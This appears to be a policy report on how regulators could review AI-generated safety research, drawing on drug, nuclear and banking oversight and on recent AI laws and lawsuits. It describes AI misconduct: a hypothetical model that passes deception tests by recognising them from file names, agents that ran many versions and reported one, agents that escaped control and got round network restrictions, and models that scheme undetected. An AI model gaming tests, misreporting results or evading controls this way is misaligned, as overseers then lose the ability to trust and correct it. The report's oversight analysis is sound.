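The NRC had people on site, the power to close the plant and a correct suspicion, but it still waited. The filters are the more useful example for AI. An embedded evaluator might see that agents rerun one kind of experiment unusually often and dismiss it, because nobody has yet learned what that pattern means.

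### Licence documents written by AI

Much of the work in licensing a reactor is paperwork. Dave analysed more than 1,200 documents about advanced reactors and found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exchanges with applicants consist largely of requests for information and audits. Companies and laboratories now hope that AI can shorten the process. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft on software that drafts safety documents.

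In a later demonstration, a tool from the company Everstar turned a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into the equivalent of part of an NRC licence application. According to the Department of Energy, the tool produced 208 pages in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that an expert who reviewed the document found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (*The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). Revision 0 is the first complete version, which engineers expect to correct. The department hasn't said how many errors the expert found.

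The demonstration converted an analysis that people had already done, so it is weak evidence of whether an AI could do the analysis. Everstar's team plans to have another AI agent compare the documents with NRC guidance, and to develop a scoring rubric that gives a confidence grade, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Such an agent could find a missing section, but it would be much less likely to notice that the original analysis had left out an accident, as NuScale's had.

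Idaho National Laboratory (2026) is studying a task that requires more judgement. It wants language models to help plant owners decide which changes to equipment or procedures need a licence amendment. Owners can make a change without asking the NRC if it passes a set of legal tests, and must otherwise apply for an amendment. A mistake would be serious, because the NRC might not see a change that the model wrongly cleared until an inspector came across it.

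The NRC doesn't seem to have published specific rules for AI-written applications. Applicants remain responsible for what they submit, even if AI wrote it. The agency has concentrated on its own use of AI. It introduced its first internal tool, SimplifAI, in 2025, and NRC slides list drafting documents, summarising meetings and preparing inspections among the tasks where AI could help its staff. If a company's AI writes an application, another AI checks it against the guidance and a third summarises it for the NRC reviewer, a mistake could pass through all three without an engineer reading the paragraph that contains it.

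### Banking: comparing forecasts with what happened

Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Riskier assets require more of it. Since the 1990s, international rules have let large banks estimate some of these risks with their own models, once supervisors have approved them. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital and usually earn a higher return on it, so a bank gains if its model understates risk.

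For trading, the traditional measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank's model puts it at $50 million and the model is right, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the next 250 trading days, about a year. Supervisors test the model by counting the days when losses exceeded that amount, which is called backtesting. In 1996, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, adopted rules that sort the results into three zones.

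| Days in 250 with losses above the estimate | Zone | Multiplier on the bank's estimate when setting capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A bank in the red zone must hold a third more capital than a bank in the green zone with the same risk estimate, and its supervisor will normally require it to fix the model. Later rules changed the multipliers but kept the 250-day test period and the zones.

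Backtesting checks a bank's model against each day's market results, which the bank can't dispute. But a year of data is a small sample. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone through bad luck. A model that underestimates risk, with losses exceeding its estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%, still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

The Federal Reserve also runs its own models. In annual stress tests, it uses them with detailed data on the largest US banks' loans and trades to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. The results affect how much capital each bank must hold. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing its models in full. Fed governor Michael Barr objected that banks could then adjust their business to look safer in the test, much as an AI agent can tune a method to a benchmark it has seen.

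### What happened when banks' own models set their capital

Three studies in finance journals suggest that banks skewed their risk estimates in their own favour. A bank that is short of capital has the most to gain from a low estimate. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own value-at-risk estimates more often in the following quarter.

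Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German bank loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks that switched to their own risk models systematically reported less risk than the loans turned out to carry, and those with more to gain underreported more. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than the reported risk would justify, which suggests that lending staff knew the loans were riskier than reported.

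Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a way to detect bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for losses. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), they used large loans that several banks had made jointly, so each bank had assessed the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of risk. An AI regulator could similarly ask several developers to assess the same incident or anonymised study, and check whether a developer is more lenient when its own release is at stake. Differences between the assessments wouldn't prove which developer was right, but they would help the regulator decide which assessments to examine more closely.

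These studies measure incentives in banks, where a small change in an estimate has an immediate financial effect, so they don't show how much wanting an earlier release affects an AI developer's assessments.

Large US banks have examiners working in their offices all year, under a law that lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, funds itself through fees based on each bank's size. In 2012, it had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank's traders in London lost more than $6 billion. That January, the unit responsible had replaced its value-at-risk model, and its reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million almost overnight. The bank's own investigation later found errors in the new model's spreadsheets, including one that divided by a sum instead of an average. A Senate investigation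 found that the OCC, despite having examiners on site, had not followed up on the warning signs it received.

### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out

For 15 years, US regulators advised banks to have their models challenged by people who understood them, had no stake in them and had enough standing to force a change. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as risk-based, meaning that banks should put more effort into checking the models that matter most. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

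The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". By that wording, if an agent writes a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent. The agencies plan to seek public comment on AI models separately, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. An opinion piece in American Banker criticizes the fact that bankers have to sort out most questions about AI for themselves in the meantime.

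Bank supervisors have understandably held off on writing rules for a technology that may look different in a year, but banks will use AI in the meantime without those rules. Drug regulators instead adopted a general method, in which they consider what the AI is for and what happens if it is wrong. This method is less likely to go out of date.

### What these regulators have that AI reviewers lack

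| | Drugs | Nuclear power | Banks | AI safety institutes (UK and US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Data on each patient | Methods, test data and audits of calculations | Daily trading results and detailed loan data | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
| Own tools | Fresh statistical analysis | Own simulation codes | Own stress-test models | Own tests of the model |
| Power to refuse | Can keep a drug off the market | Can deny a licence or close a plant | Can reject a model or require more capital | None over a model's release |
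| Steady funding | Fees and public money | Mostly fees | Charges on banks or the central bank's own income | Government budgets |

Much of this checking depends on the regulator's power to refuse approval. A drug company gives the FDA its patient data because it can't sell the drug otherwise. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so the FDA doesn't need to prove that it is dangerous. METR had no such power over Anthropic in 2025 and had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. Whether any AI regulator now has this power depends on the law. The Vioxx case shows that the power also has to last after approval, since the most important evidence may arrive later.

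Fees could solve part of the funding problem. The NRC billed about 20 times as much for fiscal 2025 as the $10 million annual budget of the US center that tests AI models. A safety institute could charge developers by the hour for reviewing their research, so a developer that submitted ten times as many studies would pay for ten times as many reviewers. The dispute over the FDA's deadlines suggests that fees need some protection from politics and from the industry that pays them.

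### No agreed measure of safety

Drug, nuclear and banking regulators can judge safety evidence against clear measures, such as whether patients survive, whether a reactor's fuel cladding stays below 2,200°F, and whether a bank's losses exceed its estimate. AI alignment has no equivalent measure. A developer can report a deception score, but experts don't agree on what score would be low enough, or even on whether the test measures deception.

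Backtesting would be much harder for AI developers than for banks. If a developer said that each of its models had a 1% chance of scheming, and it released eight models a year, it would take 31 years to collect the 250 forecasts that a bank produces in one. The developer would also need to know afterwards which models had schemed, and a model that schemed successfully would be wrongly recorded as not having done so.

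Evidence in the other fields is weaker than the numbers make it look. Drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Nuclear regulators accept simulations of accidents that have never happened. But both can check these substitutes against other evidence, such as later trials or laboratory experiments. Alignment researchers can do this only partly, using proxies such as small models trained to misbehave.

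Raw data is useful even without an agreed measure. A reviewer can see that agents ran 150 versions and reported one without knowing how low a deception score should be. It would therefore be fairly easy to apply the FDA's demand for complete records to AI-generated research, but not its practice of approving or rejecting a product based on the results.

### Reviews that take longer than the research

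Ten months is fast for a drug review, and 18 months would be fast for a reactor review. By contrast, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues finished a search in two days. An AI developer may replace its best model before an FDA-style review is over.

Approving methods instead of individual results, as the NRC does, might help AI regulators. A regulator could spend six months reviewing a developer's procedure for testing whether a training method reduces deception, then approve it for models up to a certain capability, with conditions on logging and hidden test sets. The developer's agents could then run the procedure a thousand times, and the regulator would only have to check that the runs met the conditions. This would work best for repeated, well-defined studies and would help little with new kinds of arguments about risk.

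The approval would also have to lapse when circumstances changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with new reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

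The nuclear rule on plant changes could be a model for deciding which changes need a regulator's approval. Plant owners can make many changes on their own, but they need permission if a change would more than minimally raise the chance of an accident, or if they depart from the method of analysis that the safety case relied on. Similarly, an AI developer might be free to rerun an approved test on a slightly updated model, but have to return to the regulator if the new model began to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Developers would decide for themselves whether a change needed approval, so inspectors would need to check a sample of those decisions.

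### Few government staff can do the work

Drug, nuclear and banking regulators can hire from large professions. Universities train statisticians, nuclear engineers and accountants every year, and recruits can learn an agency's methods from colleagues who have used them for decades. Few people have worked on AI alignment for even ten years, and developers can pay them far more than a government can.

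Established agencies can lose staff too. The NRC hired 72 people in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 and lost 357, while working to shorter deadlines. Its projected staffing for the year was still about 2,450 full-time posts, more than 20 times the roughly 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute.

A new agency could use outside experts as these regulators do. The FDA consults committees of doctors and statisticians about difficult drugs, and the NRC's advisory committee, whose members are mostly part-time, brought NuScale's boron problem to light. A dozen university scientists who met every month with full access to a developer's evidence might find a scenario that a small permanent staff had missed. They would need a legal right to see that evidence and rules on their ties to developers. They would also need permanent staff to do the slow work of rerunning the code and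 reading the logs before each meeting.

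## What do current laws and agreements require?

No law in force in the EU or the United States in December 2026 routinely requires outsiders to review a developer's safety research. Some rules lead outsiders to test the finished model, and one will have auditors check whether a company follows its own published policy. A hypothetical study shows what each rule covers.

Suppose a developer's agents test whether a new training method makes its next model less deceptive, and they report a large improvement. The improvement isn't real. The model behaved well because it recognised the tests from the file names the agents had given them. Nobody at the company notices, and nobody publishes the study. Staff rely on it when they deploy the model internally and again when they release it. The public sees only a line in the release report that rates the risk of deception as low.

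An outsider could catch the mistake by reading the study's code, or by testing the model and finding that it still deceives people. Checking whether the developer kept a promise to test for deception would not reveal the mistake, because the developer did run a test.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What an outsider must check | Start | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
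| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the largest models on the EU market | The model's risks, if the developer signed the Code | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Summaries, where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Nothing | January 2026 | Safety framework, release reports | $1 million per violation |
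| New York RAISE Act | Similar | Nothing | January 2027 | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Audits from January 2028 | Redacted audit report and summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Safety controls | September 2026 | Unclear | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large developers, with more duties for the largest | Compliance and, for the largest, whether safeguards are adequate | About a year after it becomes law, or later | Redacted compliance audit | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

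### Europe tests the model

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests and assess risks that arise both during development and in use. For models released before August 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply.

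The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet the Act. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues note, Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can skip this for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

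In the example, the outside evaluators would test the model and might discover that it still deceives people, which would expose the problem even though they would have no duty to read the study. Whether they discovered it would depend largely on how long they had with the model, which can be less than a week.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission could therefore obtain the flawed study, but it would first need a reason to ask. Signatories send it a report on each model, but the report on this model would probably repeat the study's conclusion.

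### Illinois audits the promise

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover much the same companies and risks. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar except for the Illinois audits. The laws' main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

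A covered developer must publish a framework for managing such risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties, but in California and New York the company could answer that it rarely does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent audits. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

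Nobody outside the company would see the flawed study under either of those laws. The release report would summarise the risk assessment, and the summary would be wrong. California and Illinois both ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption would probably cover a developer whose staff believed the study.

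Two other California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register that AI auditors had to join. It's unclear what became of either bill, but neither would have required a developer to accept an audit.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer published. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the requirements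 and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

In the example, her findings would depend on what the developer had promised. If the developer had written in its framework, "We test every model for deception before using it internally," she would confirm that the test had been run and look no further. If it had written, "Someone outside the team reruns every AI-generated study that we rely on," she would find that nobody had done so and report a violation. The law therefore covers the developer's internal research only where the developer has voluntarily committed to a standard for it.

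That gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for not rerunning studies it committed to rerun, but a commitment to "appropriate testing" would be hard to break. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Illinois legislature could fix much of this by also requiring frameworks to cover how the company checks safety evidence produced by AI agents.

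An ambitious auditor might gain more access under the current text. Her audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so she could argue that she needs to see the evidence behind the words "low risk". But the developer may stop her from taking notes or copying anything, and may require her to work on its premises. She could then read the code but would struggle to rerun it without the company's help.

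Two other Illinois provisions might bring the study to light. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. In the example, the summary would repeat the study's mistake, although a sceptical official could ask what the assessment was based on. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can also report concerns anonymously inside the company, which must normally share those reports with its officers and directors each quarter. A researcher who spotted the file names could use this channel, but only if she believed the company was breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger, and one bad study might not seem serious enough.

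The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Public embarrassment may matter more than the fines. Only the attorney general can sue.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

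According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed in the Accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", which its agreements with outside assessors are meant to support. The flawed study isn't a safety control in any ordinary sense. An assessor might examine the company's procedure for checking such studies, if it has one, but her access would depend on her contract with the developer.

### What Congress might require

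Of the federal proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would reach furthest into a developer's research. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it beyond referral to two committees.

The bill has two layers. The first is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, though a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The auditor would also have a right of access to staff and systems, whereas the Illinois law mentions only materials.

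The second layer applies to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a government-licensed body, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill explicitly includes risks from a company's internal use of its models. The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first.

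This layer would cover the flawed study. If the developer relied on the study to argue that its model was safe, a verifier would have good reason to read it, and a right of access to the code, the logs and the people who ran it. She would still have to choose it from thousands of others and notice the file names. She would also have to decide whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is how the bill defines an acceptable level, and experts could disagree about that for years.

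The licence gives the organisation a reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a fix. But the developer would still choose and pay the organisation, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the trial.

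The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power close to that of drug and nuclear regulators. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new findings. A verifier who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

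As introduced, the bill would override state rules on auditing, including those in Illinois, but that may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved. If those rules covered the safety research done in that process, the bill would be the first measure discussed here aimed directly at AI-generated research. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

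The bill will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Other federal proposals focus on the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have the Energy Department attack models with the strongest methods it expects misusers to try. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have independent auditors verify before release that a model meets federal safeguards. Under her plan, the flawed study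 would matter only if a safeguard required that kind of evidence.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also obtain a company's internal records by suing it. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53.

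IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change how it works, which could cost far more. No court has ruled on the case. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

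The complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, and it doesn't depend on whether the company's alignment research was sound. But if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal studies that show what the company knew. In the invented example, the study would probably surface this way only after the model had done harm. It might even help the developer by showing that staff honestly believed the model was safe.

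The dispute also shows that legal powers don't guarantee quick cooperation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. The suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

### Should governments require outside review?

The main argument for mandating outside review is that developers can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Companies could leave METR's four-company assessment quietly, and they can decline to renew the access contracts they signed later. A company is most likely to pull out when a review is going badly, which is when the public most needs the review. The NYU Stern center supports compulsory audits. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability, Capitol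 News Illinois reported.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act's approach. According to the NYU center, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the technology companies that lobbied hard against the Illinois law. Both already deal with outside evaluators, so a mandate would burden them less than a rival that has avoided such evaluators. Their support may still be sincere, but this is a reason not to treat it as proof that the rules are demanding.

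Critics of mandates worry that audits become box-ticking. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, who favour audits in principle, warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that badly defined audits can give false assurance about AI systems. The Illinois law is vulnerable to this, since an auditor could truthfully report that the developer in the example had fully complied. The developer's customers might reasonably conclude that somebody had checked the model.

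Others object to setting fixed rules while the technology is changing. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that included annual audits. He also thought that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Illinois largely avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but this also makes box-ticking easy. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this trade-off by letting verification organisations propose their own methods and revoking their licences if those methods become obsolete. That could work, provided the officials who review the methods can tell when one is out of date.

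*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues for a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This objection applies to state mandates in particular, and Illinois already allows for it by letting a developer comply with the state's law by following a federal law that the state has designated, as long as the federal law requires equivalent audits.

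A mandate could also create demand for auditors who don't yet exist, and lawmakers seem to expect this. The Code of Practice excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act's verification duty wouldn't start until a year after the government licensed an organisation with room for a client. METR had plenty of money but was struggling to hire. If Illinois's deadline arrives before there are enough qualified auditors, developers may turn to accounting firms that can check whether a company followed its procedures but can't tell whether a deception test works. Checking whether a company kept its promises is also much easier to staff than reviewing its research, which may be one reason legislators keep choosing it.

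Developers object that reviewers could leak trade secrets. Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let a developer restrict what reviewers take away and redact what the public reads, so the remaining risk is mostly that a reviewer remembers something useful and later works for a rival. The FRONTIER Act would also require a verification organisation to describe in its report any material limit on its access. The government would then at least learn that a developer had refused to show the verifier something, which no one outside the company is sure to learn today.

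## Should outside review come before a result is used or afterwards?

The EU's Code of Practice brings in outside evaluators around a model's release, while Illinois's auditors will review a company's past year. Timing also matters for a single piece of AI-generated research, because a developer can start using a result the day its agents report it.

A pre-approval gate is a rule that nobody may rely on a result until reviewers have approved it. In a post hoc audit, the developer uses the result straight away and reviewers check it later, often as part of a sample. In continuous review, outsiders follow the work as it happens.

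### One result under each arrangement

Suppose a developer's agents report a training method that makes a model much less deceptive. As in the earlier example, the model has only learned to recognise the deception tests, because the agents gave the test files revealing names.

When review comes first, the developer sends the code, the logs and the retrained model to an outside team and waits before using the method. If a reviewer reruns the tests under neutral file names and the model starts deceiving again, the method goes back to the agents and the developer has lost only some time. But if the reviewer misses the problem, the developer has a false result with an outsider's approval, which its staff may trust more than they would have without the review.

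With an audit, staff use the method to train the next model that same week, then deploy the model inside the company and later release it. Three months later, an outside team samples the quarter's studies, and if this one is included, a reviewer may spot the file names. The developer then has to retrain the model and recheck every later study that assumed the method worked. But the auditor can see how the model behaved in use, which a gate reviewer can't. If transcripts show the model lying to customers, she has good reason to review this study even if it isn't in her sample.

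A continuous reviewer might see the file names while the agents are still running the tests. She mentions them to a researcher, and the agents start again with neutral ones. Fixing the mistake this way takes the least work, but someone has to be watching at the right moment, and constant watching takes a lot of resources. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's automated monitoring of its own agents adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The reviewer has also now helped to design the study, so if someone later asks her whether it is sound, she will be judging her own advice.

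Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, treat periodic reviews with follow-up after incidents as a stopgap until continuous review is feasible. But a continuous reviewer may be able to watch everything and still have no power to stop a developer from using a result before she has finished checking it. The developer therefore still has to decide whether to require that her check come first.

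### When a gate is worth the wait

A gate is worth its delay when

p × d × L × (1 − r) > C

Here *p* is the chance that the result contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that reviewers find the error, and *L* is the loss if the developer relies on a wrong result. *r* is the share of that loss that a later audit could undo, and *C* is the loss from waiting.

The left side compares a gate with an audit by the same reviewers. If there is an error and they find it, a gate prevents the whole loss, while an audit recovers only the share *r*, so the gate's advantage is the rest of the loss.

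Suppose a result has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, reviewers catch half of such errors, and using a flawed result causes a loss of 1,000 units, while waiting for review causes a loss of 10. If none of the loss from an error can be undone, review before use prevents an average loss of 25, so the developer should wait. If a later audit could undo 90% of that loss, review before use is worth only 2.5, and the developer should use the result and have it audited afterwards. The two options are equally good when an audit can undo 60% of the loss.

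The rule assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find the error before and after the developer uses the result. Auditors who review afterwards may do better, because they have more time and can see how the model behaved. If they find 80% of errors and can undo half the loss, the advantage of reviewing first falls from 12.5 to 5, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting.

The rule is more useful for comparing different uses of the same result than for producing a trustworthy number, because nobody has measured these quantities for alignment research. The figures below are invented, with *p* and *d* fixed at 5% and 50%.

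| What the developer does with the result | Loss if wrong | Share an audit could undo | Value of a gate | Cost of waiting | Gate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes it as a paper | 20 | 90% | 0.05 | 1 | No |
| Trains a model with the method, but keeps every other safeguard | 200 | 80% | 1 | 10 | No |
| Monitors the model less, because it now seems honest | 1,000 | 20% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Lets the model check research on its successor | 5,000 | 0% | 125 | 10 | Yes |

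The study is equally likely to be wrong in all four rows, but more depends on it in some than in others. A developer would therefore do better to require outside review before particular uses of a result than before any use at all.

### Which failures a later audit can undo

The answer depends heavily on *r*, the share of the loss that can be undone, which is hard to estimate. If a developer discovers only after deployment that a model is misaligned, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, and the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, *r* is close to zero and the case for requiring review before a result is used is strong.

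Many failures can be at least partly reversed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it and restore the previous version. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But someone first has to notice the problem and give the instruction. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as breaking into another company's systems. And if the developer has published the model's weights, other people will keep their copies.

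Errors become harder to undo as other work builds on them. In the month after the agents report their method, the developer might be able to undo 90% of the damage by retraining one model. Once that model has helped to check the research on its successor, that share might fall to 30%. With the same numbers as before, the value of a gate rises from 2.5 to 17.5 between those two dates, so an audit is a reasonable substitute for a gate only if it finishes early enough. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would often be too late, since a developer may release several models in a year.

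### What waiting costs

The method might well work, in which case requiring review before use delays a safety improvement. Suppose a deceptive model is already in public use, and each week without the fix means a loss of 3 units. With a 95% chance that the method is sound, a six-week review adds about 17 units (0.95 × 6 × 3) to the expected loss from waiting. That brings the total to 27, so requiring review first is no longer worthwhile, even if nothing can be undone.

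Waiting doesn't cause this harm if the method is meant for a model that nobody is using yet, because the model can't deceive anyone in the meantime. The developer can also often avoid the harm by using the method immediately but not counting it in the safety assessment until reviewers pass it. Staff would keep monitoring the model as closely as before. They should save a copy of the model from before the training, because if the method teaches the model to recognise tests, the tests that could reveal this would no longer be reliable.

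Slow outside review before results are used could delay safety research in general. When OpenAI tightened security in its research environments last summer, the work caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", Help Net Security reports, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff had upgraded their environments. OpenAI partly dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Outside reviewers could also put safety work first in their queue, though developers would then have a reason to describe other work as safety work.

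A developer that waits may also lose customers to rivals that don't, which raises *C*. The gate may also prevent less harm than it seems to. If there is a 30% chance that a rival's model would cause the same disaster anyway, a gate otherwise worth 25 is worth only 17.5, and at 60% it is worth no more than *C*. This reduction applies only to disasters that either company could cause. If a developer's model lies to its own users, the gate is just as useful to those users however careless rivals are.

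OpenAI has used the competitive argument to call for common rules. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the cost of pausing training in September as a reason for shared standards. The requirement would apply to models across the industry, but not to individual studies.

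The proposal doesn't yet solve the problem because it leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist also concedes that scores are hard to compare between developers. A company that waits at the agreed threshold would therefore have trouble telling whether its rivals were waiting too.

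Developers sometimes accept delays without such an agreement. After an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, although it said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. An outside review of a few weeks would be within the range of delays that companies have already accepted, at least if not every study needed one.

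### Provisional approval for drugs

Drug regulators have tried a compromise between review before use and review afterwards. Since 1992, the FDA has had an accelerated approval process for drugs that treat serious illnesses. The agency can approve a drug that affects a substitute measure, such as tumour size, before the company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company can then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

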